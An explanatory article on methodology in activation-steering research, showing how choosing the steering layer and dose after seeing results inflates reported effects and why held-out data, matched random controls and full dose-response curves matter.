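# Pre-registration and frozen settings in interpretability experiments: how choosing the steering dose and layer after seeing results inflates claims

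## Steering experiments and the choices they leave open

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. The experimenter adds a vector (a long list of numbers) to the intermediate values the model computes between input and output, without changing the model's weights or the prompt. A suitable vector can make the model refuse more requests, for example, or admit more of its mistakes.

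Engineers value steering as a way to control models with little compute. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, steering also serves as evidence. If adding a certain vector makes a model refuse, that vector probably has something to do with how the model produces refusals. The size of the effect matters for both uses, and it depends on settings the experimenter must choose, above all where in the model to add the vector and how strongly. Experimenters often choose these settings by trying many and looking at the results.

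### Activations, layers and the steering formula

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds information to it, some of it from the other tokens. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine how probable each token is as the next one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Larger models have more layers and longer vectors.

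Steering changes the residual stream at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, α is the dose, and h′ is the shifted activation that the next layer receives. The remaining layers then run as usual. If v has length 1 and α is 8, the activation moves 8 units along v. A dose of zero leaves the activation unchanged, and a negative dose moves it in the opposite direction. Papers also call the dose a coefficient, strength, scale or multiplier, and write it as λ or c.

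Steering is not guaranteed to work. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model encodes concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space, with more of the concept further along the direction. Braun judges the strong version, which covers nearly all concepts, almost certainly false for current architectures. A good deal of evidence supports a weaker version, that some concepts are roughly linear over a useful range.

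### How experimenters build a steering vector

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 under the name Activation Addition. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), the expanded version of their paper, describes how to steer a model with just one pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations on a new prompt made its continuations more positive. The method also requires a layer and a dose, which Turner and colleagues chose by grid search, trying combinations of the two, usually with doses from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24.

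Most later work averages over many pairs. One of Braun's examples concerns short-sightedness. The prompt offers 100 dollars after a week, option A, or 10 dollars now, option B. Braun ran the model twice on this prompt, once with the answer B already filled in and once with A, and recorded the activation at the answer letter in layer 13. The steering vector is the average difference over 250 such pairs:

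v = (1/N) Σ [h(short-sighted answer) − h(patient answer)]

The subtraction largely cancels what the two texts share, such as the topic and the wording of the question, but leaves in any unintended differences between them. If the short-sighted answer were always B, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters A and B, so the contrast texts need to be chosen carefully.

Another method trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of activation apart and uses its weights as the direction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* to restore honesty and compassion in models under malicious instructions. They compared their directions with the simple average difference by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The mean similarity was 0.99 for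 compassion in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen3.6-27B, where the two methods produced noticeably different vectors.

### How experimenters score the effect

The simplest score is how often the model shows a behaviour. *Genesis Steering* (2026) counted how many of 100 prompts Llama-3.1-8B refused at each dose. One vector produced 26 refusals at dose 2, 54 at dose 4 and 96 at dose 6. With only 100 prompts, the standard error on the 26% refusal rate is more than 4 percentage points.

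The logit difference is a finer score. It is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not, and the steering effect is this difference with steering minus the same difference without it. Suppose the logit of the short-sighted answer is 5 below that of the patient answer before steering and 1 below it afterwards. The effect is +4, which looks substantial, but the model still prefers the patient answer, so a rate would show no change. Braun also reports the share of prompts on which the difference moves the wrong way, because a positive average effect can hide many such cases.

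For longer answers, researchers usually use a second language model as a judge. Herbster and colleagues had one rate honesty or compassion from 0 to 100 and separately rate coherence, meaning whether the text is fluent and well organised, because strong steering can make the text incoherent.

### The open choices

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) list the choices in a steering pipeline in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, where they use steering to generate harmful text for training safety detectors. They count 14 hyperparameters, or adjustable settings, and say that in the main experiments they varied two, model size and dose, and fixed the other twelve. But their table has 15 rows and marks four as varied, since it includes the method for building the vector and the number of layers steered, which they also compared.

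| Stage | Choice | What Deshpande and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast texts | Pairing rule | Random matching |
| | Number of pairs | 128 |
| | Model | Varied: 7 or 32 billion parameters |
| Building the vector | Method | Varied: four methods |
| | Settings inside each method | Defaults from earlier papers |
| | Place of recording | Residual stream after each layer |
| | Token of recording | Last token of the input |
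| Steering | Operation | h + λv |
| | Place of steering | Same as place of recording |
| | Layers steered | Varied: all, or one in a side experiment |
| | Dimensions steered | All |
| | Dose | Varied: ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| | Adjustment of dose per example | None |
| | Tokens steered | Last token at every step |
| | Text generation | Temperature 1.0, 256 tokens, one response per prompt |

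Even after a team fixes a setting, other values may be just as reasonable. Twelve choices with only two reasonable values each allow 4,096 combinations, and another team could defend a different one. A row in the table also may not show that a setting was chosen by search. The table gives "defaults" for the settings inside each method, but for one of the four methods the appendix describes a search over 36 combinations on validation data.

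Some of these rows, such as which tokens to steer, can change the result a lot. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a prompt that told it to deflect questions about its own failures, which lowered its honesty score to 24. They then steered it by plain addition at layer 26 with a dose of 4. The score rose to 75 when they steered every token, including those of the prompt, but only to 38 when they steered the response alone with the same vector, layer and dose. A reader who knew the layer and dose but not the token position could not tell which score to expect.

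The choice of contrast texts is a less clear-cut case. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall.

Papers do not share a unit for the steering dose. Herbster and colleagues tested three steering methods. In plain addition, a dose of 1 equals the average gap between honest and dishonest activations. The second method moves each token that looks dishonest to a target point, and the dose is how many standard deviations that point lies beyond the honest average. The third reflects the activation across the boundary between the two groups, and a dose of 1 is a full reflection. The best doses for honesty were 4, 36 and 4, respectively, but the two doses of 4 are in different units. Even within one method, the scale depends on how many layers the experimenter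 steers. Deshpande and colleagues got almost equally good detectors from a dose of 0.7 at all layers and a dose of 9 at a single layer.

The catalogue covers only the choices made up to the point where the model produces its text. The experimenter still has to choose the test prompts, the metric and usually a coherence filter, which discards settings that make the text incoherent. Herbster and colleagues required at least 90 percent of the coherence of the normal, well-instructed model. That model scored 95, so the threshold was 85.5, and their best honesty settings for the three methods passed with 89, 87 and 89. A threshold of 95 percent, or a score of 90.25, would have been just as easy to justify, and all three settings would have failed it.

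Experimenters also choose when to stop. They can add prompts, try another layer, or extend the range of doses if the highest one still looks promising. Two of the three best honesty doses in Herbster and colleagues' study, the 36 and the second 4, were the highest tried for those methods. A wider range might have produced a different winner, or might have produced gibberish.

### The scale of one published sweep

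A sweep is an experiment run at many settings to compare them. Herbster and colleagues swept all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, with five doses for plain addition and seven for each of the other two methods. If they ran every dose at every layer, that makes 1,520 settings per trait at one token position, and twice as many across both positions. Each setting used 112 prompts for honesty and 40 for compassion, so the honesty sweep would require about 170,000 responses at a single token position.

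Herbster and colleagues built each vector from 50 training scenarios and ran the sweep on separate test prompts. They then picked the settings with the highest trait score among those that passed the coherence filter. This means they used the same 112 prompts to choose the setting for honesty and to measure its score of 77. They argue that a small test set is enough to choose settings because the differences between layers are large compared with the noise at any one setting. The case for their honesty vector also does not depend on the sweep alone, since the vector raised the model's score on MASK, a public honesty benchmark, from 53.6 to 81.2 percent with the second method.

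### Separating the search from the test

Discovery data is the data an experimenter uses to choose the vector, the layer, the dose and often the hypothesis. Held-out data is data that played no part in those choices. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success, and kept 2,253 new cases for the causal tests. Splitting prompts into training and test sets may not keep the test prompts held out. If someone uses their scores to pick the dose, they become discovery data, even if they were not used to build the vector.

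An analysis is exploratory if the experimenter chose it after seeing the results, and confirmatory if the experimenter fixed it before the results existed. Both are legitimate, and one study can contain both. *SteerCheck* (2026) chose one layer for each combination of model and behaviour, using data reserved for construction, before opening the confirmation data. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested six steering strengths and called the full sweep "descriptive", which is a fair label for a comparison across settings.

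A matched random control is a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, added at the same place. It shows how much of an effect comes from pushing the activations, whatever the direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) drew five random vectors, scaled each to the length of the steering vector, and kept them fixed across all prompts and answer formats. The control matters because a random push can itself change behaviour. In *Genesis Steering*, a random direction left the refusal rate between 16 and 18 percent at every dose, but in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.8 at strength 32. The steering effects there were several times larger, but with a weaker vector, most of the apparent effect could have come from the push itself.

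Machine learning adopted pre-registration from other sciences. Experimenters make a dated record of their hypotheses, settings and planned analysis before they see the results. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, stored their success criteria in git, which keeps a history of changes to files, before they scored any held-out case.

Without such a record or fresh data, a reader often has only the sweep and its best setting to go by. The best setting's score reflects both the vector's effect and luck with the prompts tested, so it will usually overstate how well the same setting works on new prompts.

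## How picking the best setting inflates the measured effect

A steering vector's true effect at a given setting is its average effect over an unlimited supply of prompts. With 50 or 100 prompts, the measured effect will be somewhat higher or lower by chance. Reporting the best of many such measurements therefore tends to overestimate the true effect. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

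Even if every score in the sweep is an unbiased estimate for its own setting, the highest score will be too high on average.

### Why the highest score is too high

The measured effect at setting i is

xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where μᵢ is the true effect and εᵢ is noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the experimenter picks a setting before seeing any scores, the noise cancels out over repeated experiments, and xᵢ equals μᵢ on average.

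When an experimenter runs k settings and reports the highest score, that score is at least as high as the score of the setting with the largest true effect, because that setting is one of the k. On average, the reported score is therefore at least as high as the largest true effect, and it is higher whenever chance can change which setting wins. Chance may also make a setting with a smaller true effect score highest, which further widens the gap between the reported score and the score on new prompts.

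The size of the bias is easiest to work out when all k settings have the same true effect μ and their noise is independent and normally distributed. Then

expected best score = μ + σmₖ

where mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The first few tries therefore do much of the damage, and going from 100 settings to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

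The expected maximum of the εᵢ is at most σ√(2 ln k). For any t > 0, e^(t·max ε) is at most the sum of e^(tεᵢ) over all k settings, and each term has mean e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the expected maximum is then at most ln k + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2 ln k)/σ gives the bound. The derivation does not assume independence, so the bound also holds when the settings' scores are correlated.

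### A sweep in which nothing works

Suppose an experimenter tests a useless vector on 100 prompts at each of 160 settings (32 layers × 5 doses). The model shows the behaviour in 50% of its responses whatever the setting. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. For 160 draws, mₖ is about 2.67, so if the settings are independent, the best one should score about 50 + 2.67 × 5, or 63%. The experimenter could report a 13-point effect from a vector that does nothing. On 100 new prompts, the same setting would score 50% on average.

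| Sweep | Standard error | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 independent settings, 100 prompts each | 5.0 points | 63% |
| 10 independent settings, 100 prompts each | 5.0 points | 58% |
| 160 independent settings, 1,000 prompts each | 1.6 points | 54% |

Cutting the number of settings from 160 to 10 removes less than half of the bias, while using ten times as many prompts removes about two thirds. The k in the formula is the number of all settings tried, including those the team dropped before writing the paper.

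Real sweeps can be noisier than this example. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) swept 22 layers and 5 doses, using only 50 multiple-choice questions to choose the setting. If the true accuracy were 50% at every setting, the standard error would be 7 points and the best of 110 independent settings would score about 68%. Hundia and colleagues avoided reporting such an inflated score by choosing settings on one set of questions and measuring the reported accuracy on another. Without the second set, they would have had only the inflated score to report.

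A significance test on the best setting fails in a similar way. At the usual 5% level, one useless setting passes by chance 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of k independent useless settings passes is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for 5 settings, 40% for 10 and 99.97% for 160. About 8 of the 160 would pass in a typical sweep. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, compare hyperparameter search with p-hacking, the psychologists' name for trying analyses until one of them comes out significant. A hypothesis test assumes a single result, they argue, and a large enough search makes false positives almost certain.

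The experimenter can control false positives by requiring a higher score. In the example, a single setting needs to score about 58% to pass a one-sided test, and dividing the 5% false-positive rate among 160 settings raises the requirement to about 67%. This does not correct the size of the measured effect. A weak vector needs a lot of luck to reach 67%, so the higher threshold makes the overestimate worse among the vectors that pass.

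### Neighbouring layers and doses

A sweep of 160 settings rarely amounts to 160 independent tries. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so a vector added at layer 12 is still largely present after layer 13. A dose of 4 moves the activation most of the way to where a dose of 5 would. Experimenters also normally use the same prompts at every setting, so if the sample happens to include many prompts on which the model is easy to steer, all the scores rise together.

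Luck that all settings share cannot favour one of them over another. If the noise has the same correlation ρ between every pair of settings, the expected excess falls to

σ√(1 − ρ)mₖ

If the settings' scores had a correlation of about two thirds, the best of the 160 settings would score 58%, the same as the best of 10 independent ones. Real correlations are higher between neighbouring settings than between distant layers, so the effective number of tries can't be worked out from the size of the grid alone. The luck that all the settings share can still make the winning score wrong, but it is as likely to make it too low as too high.

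Neighbouring settings can also have similar true effects, which helps in judging whether a peak is real. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a grid close to the worked example, with 31 layers, 3 doses and 100 requests per cell. All three aspects of style that the judge model scored responded strongly in layers 11 to 13, and from layer 19 on, a larger dose brought little or no benefit. Strong effects in three adjacent layers are harder to attribute to chance than a strong effect in one, although layers tested on the same prompts also share some of their random error.

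Other sweeps have a single sharp peak. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) steered Llama 3.1 models along a direction that separates text about the model's own processing from ordinary description, and counted "introspective" words such as "loop" and "shimmer". In the 70-billion-parameter model, steering at layer 5 increased the count about eight times as much as steering at the next-best layer, and steering at the adjacent layers had very little effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, layer 2 was best, but the paper gives its lead over the next-best layer as about threefold in one place and 1.5-fold in another. A sharp peak can be real, but because adjacent layers don't show a similar effect, it needs more repeated runs than a broad peak before anyone relies on its height.

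The bias also depends on how much the true effects differ. Suppose one of the 160 settings raises the rate to 70% and the other 159 leave it at 50%. In about one sweep in ten, an ineffective setting will score higher than the effective one. The highest score will average about 70%, while the true rate at the setting that produced it will average about 68%. The overestimate is about 2 points, compared with 13 when no setting has an effect.

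### Tuned vectors and untuned controls

A control does not remove the bias if only the steering vector went through the search. In the example, the experimenter might run a matched random vector at the winning layer and dose, where the steering vector scored 63%. The random vector would score 50% on average because it was tested once, whereas 63% was the steering vector's best score in 160 tries. The vectors would therefore appear to differ by 13 points on average, even though neither has any effect.

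If the experimenter sweeps the random vector over the same 160 settings and takes its best score, that score also reaches about 63%, and the difference between the two vectors averages zero. The biases cancel exactly only when both vectors are useless. Luck raises the best score less for a vector with one clearly superior setting than for a vector whose scores are all alike, so an equal search slightly understates the effect of a vector that works.

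In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user's stated opinion. Their main score is the logit difference between the agreeing answer and the other one. For each role vector, they picked the dose at which it differed most from the average of ten random vectors. They did this on a separate split of the questions, because choosing the dose on the test data would inflate the results. Applied to the test questions, their rule would have maximised the contrast they wanted to measure.

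Kelkar and colleagues then compared the role vectors with random vectors at the same dose. On Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors lowered the sycophancy score by an average of 0.15, and the role vectors lowered it by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more. On Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors lowered it by an average of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the role vectors lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so someone who tried ten random vectors on Qwen and kept the strongest could expect about as large an effect as the role vectors had. Kelkar and colleagues say that part of the effect on Qwen may reflect a general sensitivity to steering.

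Choosing the vector is also a search. The three critical roles in the main comparison, Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, come from a broader experiment with 24 conditions. Kelkar and colleagues disclose this and report four of the dropped conditions in an appendix.

### Measured cases from other parts of machine learning

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens to a selected result on data that played no part in the selection. Neither concerns steering.

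In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three types of image classifier on three datasets, 50 times each. Accuracy varies from one training run to the next, and Huang wanted to cancel some of this variation with a statistic from early in training, such as the loss on validation images. A bad statistic increases the variance instead. The logs contained between 672 and 1,719 candidate statistics for each pairing of classifier and dataset. Huang sorted them into five families, which gave 45 combinations of family, classifier and dataset.

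Huang first used all 50 runs to pick the best statistic for each of the 45 combinations, and the chosen statistics reduced the variance in 44 of them. Huang then repeated the selection using about 40 runs at a time and scored each chosen statistic on the runs left out. Tested this way, the chosen statistics increased the variance in 39 of the 45 combinations. For one classifier, ViT-Tiny on the CIFAR-10 images, a search across all families increased the variance by 38%, while a statistic that Huang had fixed in advance reduced it by 14%.

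Selection bias explains only part of the reversal. The first figure is too optimistic because the same runs were used for choosing and scoring, but the nested selector also had fewer runs to base its choices on and probably made worse ones. Searching hundreds of candidates with 40 runs is also a harsher test than most steering sweeps. The exceptions still fit the theory. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, where a few statistics carried a strong signal, the search across all families reduced the variance on all three datasets, by 13 to 34%.

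Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, found a much smaller decline. Jha removed three quarters of the expert sub-networks from a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model to save memory, then looked for ways to repair the damage. He chose a repair using one set of programming problems, froze it, and tested it on two sets he had not yet used.

| Problems | Number | Gain from the repair | 95% interval |
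|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 120 | 10.8 points | 3.3 to 18.3 |
| Confirmation | 64 | 6.2 points | 0.8 to 13.3 |
| Final test | 130 | 9.2 points | 3.1 to 15.4 |

Jha says a smaller gain on the confirmation problems is to be expected because he selected the method on the development problems. But the drop could just as well be chance, since the intervals overlap widely and most of the gain came back in the final test. Jha also chose between only two trained repairs. If both were equally good and their errors were independent, a standard error of nearly 4 points would make the winner's score about 2 points too high on average, so there was little selection bias to begin with.

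An earlier repair in the same study did worse. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, designed an edit to the pruned model's weights after seeing the development results. The edited model solved 81 of the 120 development problems and the unedited one solved 71, which looked like a clear improvement. Jha then froze the edit and tested it on 124 other problems, allowing longer answers. This time the edited model solved 68 and the unedited one solved 74. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 12.9 percentage points to a gain of 3.2, so the edit may have no effect.

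### The missing measurement in steering

The direct way to measure the bias in steering is to run one sweep, pick the best setting, and report its score on both the prompts used to pick it and new ones. No known steering study makes this comparison, so the actual size of the bias remains unmeasured. The formulas only show how large it could be under given assumptions.

Some studies come close to making this comparison. Hundia and colleagues had both kinds of score for three models and five behaviours but published only the test results. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, lists the validation scores of its winning settings, which are one of the two scores the comparison needs.

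Dadfar retested a winning layer with many more runs. After the sweep of the 8-billion-parameter model, a single steered response at layer 2 contained 952 introspective words, compared with 6 in an unsteered one. Over 200 runs, half of them steered, steering raised the average from 11.2 to 14.1 such words per 1,000 characters, or about half a standard deviation. We can't calculate how much the effect shrank, because the first result is a raw count and the steered response may have been much longer. But the results do show that a striking example at the best setting is a poor guide to the average effect there.

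Dadfar reports another decline, from a test of whether the direction separates introspective prompts from other prompts. The two groups lay 8.87 standard deviations apart with 10 prompts and 4.27 apart with 40. Dadfar attributes the fall to small-sample inflation, but the usual correction for small samples would lower the first figure only to about 8, so chance or the more varied prompts in the second test must account for most of it. Dadfar did not choose among settings in this test, so the decline illustrates small-sample noise rather than selection bias. However, researchers who pick the best setting from a sweep can be comparing numbers this unstable.

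### When reusing the test data does little harm

Machine learning researchers have chosen models by their test scores for decades, but others have found surprisingly little evidence that this inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections long used to compare classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones. If researchers had been selecting models that were lucky with the old images, the top models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were somewhat harder.

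Later work strengthened that reading. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the replication had matched new images to old ones. The replication selected images using noisy estimates of how readily people recognised them, which let in harder images than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found similar evidence beyond image classification. They examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants see their scores on one test set while a hidden one decides the winner, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible set.

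According to the formulas, this bias should be small for ImageNet. Its usual test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error for a classifier with 75% accuracy is about 0.2 points. Even picking the best of a million equally good classifiers would inflate the measured accuracy by at most about 1 point. The bias is smaller still because classifiers tend to fail on the same images.

Good steering settings may often form a broad plateau, in which case it hardly matters which of them is picked, and there is some evidence for this. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses steering during training, describes choosing the layer with 500 validation examples. On one model this picked the layer that was also best on the test data, and on another it picked one of two layers tied for best. Hundia and colleagues compared the winner of their full sweep with layers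 they had shortlisted without a sweep, in 60 cases across models, behaviours and ways of building the vector. The winner on the validation data always scored at least as high as the shortlisted layers on the test data. Test sets of 50 and 32 items would normally produce a less consistent order, so the result would be worth checking on larger ones.

These results concern whether the experimenter picks a good setting, not whether the reported score is accurate. Suppose 20 settings all have a true rate of 70%. Any of them is a good choice, but if their noise is independent, the highest measured score will be about 79%. A plateau prevents this inflation only if the settings on it also share the same noise. A plateau can also make it nearly arbitrary which setting wins. In one set of results in *SteeringSafety*, the best layers for five steering methods on Qwen2.5-3B ranged from 11 to 25, while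 the methods' validation scores differed by only 3 points.

The reassuring result from image classifiers also applies to steering when the test set is large or the effect is many times the standard error. For example, the honesty vector of Herbster and colleagues raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 24 to about 75 on 112 prompts. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the bias from picking the best of all 1,520 settings would be at most about 11 points. Luck in the sweep cannot explain a rise of 51 points, though it could easily put one of two good layers 3 points ahead of the other.

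In a sweep of a hundred or more settings, with 50 or 100 prompts each, the best setting of a useless vector would show an improvement of about 10 or 15 points. The reassurance from ImageNet does not apply to a sweep that finds an improvement of this size, because a test set of 50 has a standard error more than 30 times that of ImageNet's. Such sweeps are not unusual, and Hundia and colleagues note that their sets of 50 and 32 items match the sizes in earlier steering work.

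## Why one dose cannot stand for a steering effect

With unlimited test prompts, an experimenter could measure the effect at every dose exactly and eliminate selection bias, but the score at the best dose could still mislead. A vector may do nothing at one dose, change the intended behaviour at another and produce gibberish at a third, so a result at one dose does not show how the vector behaves at the others.

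### From no effect to incoherent text

A dose-response curve plots the measured effect against the dose. For a vector that works, the curve usually starts nearly flat, because a small dose rarely changes which token the model picks. The curve then rises, sometimes as steeply as the refusal counts in *Genesis Steering*. It then has to level off, since a model that already refuses nearly every prompt has little room to refuse more. At still higher doses, the model stops producing coherent text.

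*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov et al., 2026) derives part of this shape mathematically. As the dose grows, tokens unrelated to the target concept start becoming less likely while tokens that express it are still becoming more likely. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) summarises three more results from that paper, each proved under simplifying assumptions. The strength of the concept follows an S-shaped curve as the dose increases, and the context shifts or stretches that curve along the dose axis. At small doses, the increase in the model's error in predicting its training text is proportional to the square of the dose, so doubling the dose quadruples the added error. At very large doses, the logits approach values that no longer depend on the prompt.

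The loss of the prompt comes from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. In simplified form, the layer receives

(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

where ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector. As α grows, this approaches v/‖v‖, and h, which holds everything the model has computed about the prompt, drops out. Suppose h has length 50, v has length 1, and the two are at right angles. At a dose of 10, the part that comes from h has length 0.98 after rescaling. At a dose of 500, it has length 0.10, and the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt was.

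Scoring methods return a number even for text that makes no sense. A classifier that detects refusals finds none in gibberish, so the refusal rate falls. If the classifier counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal, the rate rises. A word count like Dadfar's can rise sharply because the model keeps repeating one of the counted words. A logit difference settles at a value that depends only on the steering vector and may have either sign. An experimenter who looks only at the score can mistake any of these changes for an effect on the intended behaviour.

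### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Engineers usually tune a steering vector on single chat prompts. They may then use it in an agent, a model that works through a task over many turns and calls tools along the way. Pinto, an independent researcher, tested whether a dose means the same thing in both settings. An earlier study by Pinto had summarised the difference as a gain:

T = Δagent / Δchat

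Here Δagent and Δchat are the changes in behaviour that the vector causes in the agent and in chat. The earlier study measured T at one dose per model and treated it as a constant, so it classified models with T above 1 as amplifiers and those with T below 1 as attenuators.

For the new study, Pinto swept the dose in both settings. The study has eight cells, each of which pairs one of six models with a change in behaviour, either more refusals or fewer, and most used about 200 prompts. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results in each setting and took its midpoint, the dose that produces half of the full effect. Pharmacologists call this dose the EC50. The midpoint shift is

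dEC50 = EC50(agent) − EC50(chat)

and a positive value means that the agent needs a higher dose than the chat model to get halfway.

Five cells qualified for the test of T. Of the other three, two failed a check on the high-dose end of their curves, and Pinto added the third, from Gemma-3-12B, after finalizing the list.

| Cell | T across doses | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | dEC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
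| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 0.067 to 1.108 | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 3.877 to 0.590 | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 2.011 to 0.905 | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 2.607 to 0.873 | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 10.050 to 0.835 | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 |

T crossed 1 in all five cells. Llama-3.1-8B looks like a strong attenuator at the dose where T is 0.067 and a mild amplifier at its top dose, where T is 1.108. The result also depends on how the doses are combined. When Pinto compared the areas under the two Llama curves instead of the effects at the top dose, the ratio was 0.966, with an interval entirely below 1.

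A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose the effect in each setting is

Mαˢ / (αˢ + mˢ)

where M is the largest possible effect, m is the midpoint and s is the steepness, which is the same in both settings. At very low doses, T is close to (Magent/Mchat)(mchat/magent)ˢ. At very high doses, the midpoints no longer matter and T approaches Magent/Mchat. With midpoints of 5 in chat and 6 in the agent, a steepness of 4 and a largest effect that is 10% greater in the agent, T climbs from 0.53 to 1.10. Someone who tested only a low dose would conclude that the agent setting halves the effect, and someone who tested only a high dose would conclude that it slightly strengthens it.

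We therefore can't tell from one value of T whether the agent needs a different dose or has a different maximum. In an example Pinto gives from the data, Llama-3.1-8B has a T of 1.00 at a dose of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B steered towards refusal has a T of 1.04 at a dose of 53, with overlapping intervals. Although the two models have similar T values, Llama's midpoint moved up in the agent setting and Qwen's moved down.

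The most extreme values of T deserve less weight than the crossing. A rate cannot change by more than 100 percentage points, so a T of 10.050 means that the effect in chat was at most about 10 points. A small error in an effect that small changes the ratio a lot. Noise is still unlikely to explain the general pattern, because T changed with dose by more than the sampling error in four of the five cells.

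The claim that midpoints can move in either direction is weaker, since only Llama supports it. Pinto also registered a stricter rule that drops the highest doses, and under that rule the interval for Llama's shift runs from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. The shift also does not fully describe the change, because in three of the five cells the curves had moved by different amounts at a quarter and at three quarters of the full effect.

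### A midpoint beyond the collapse

Incoherent text can change the shape of a dose-response curve, as happened in one of the two cells that failed the high-dose check. Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal, and at a dose of 30 the response in the agent reached 0.995 out of a maximum of 1, although only about 23% of the outputs were still coherent. At the next dose, 43, about 1% were coherent and the response dropped to −0.005.

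The fitting procedure treated this drop as the main feature of the curve. It placed the agent's midpoint at 37, between the last two doses, which gave a shift of +20.4, the largest positive one in the study. When Pinto instead used the dose at which the measured response first crossed the halfway level, the shift was −3.6. Neither number is a usable estimate, and Pinto excluded the cell under a rule fixed in advance. The rule rejects a cell if either midpoint lies above the dose where the steering vector's effect stops standing out from that of matched random vectors. The exclusion removed evidence that would have supported Pinto's claim of shifts in both directions.

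Pinto had also built a predictor of the midpoint shift, which ranked the first four models perfectly and still did so when a fifth was added. Before sweeping Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that its shift would be positive and the largest of the six models' shifts relative to activation size. The measured shift was −886, with an interval from −945 to −806, and Pinto reported that the predictor had been refuted. A useless predictor would rank four models perfectly by chance one time in 24, and a researcher who tries several versions is more likely to find one that does.

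In this single-author preprint, an autonomous AI research loop wrote the registrations, ran the experiments and scored the outcomes, while Pinto set the direction and reviewed the work. Pinto also lists errors in the controls. The score meant to be independent of response length still correlates with it, and the fitted curves do not subtract the effect of the random vectors. Subtracting that effect left the conclusions about the shift unchanged in five of the eight cells. The exact midpoints could well change in a replication. The finding that T depends on dose is more likely to hold, because it follows from almost any pair of curves that are not proportional to each other.

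### Units of dose

Gemma's shift of −886 and Llama's +1 can't be compared directly because they are in different units. A raw dose is a multiple of the steering vector, and its effect depends on the length of the model's activations before steering. The top doses in Pinto's sweeps ranged from 13 to 4,096. Using the ratio of agent dose to chat dose avoids part of the problem. The agent reached its midpoint at 62% of the chat dose in Gemma and at 63% in Qwen2.5-7B steered towards refusal, although the raw shifts differ by a factor of about 70.

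Another option is to express the dose as a fraction of the activation's length:

relative dose = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

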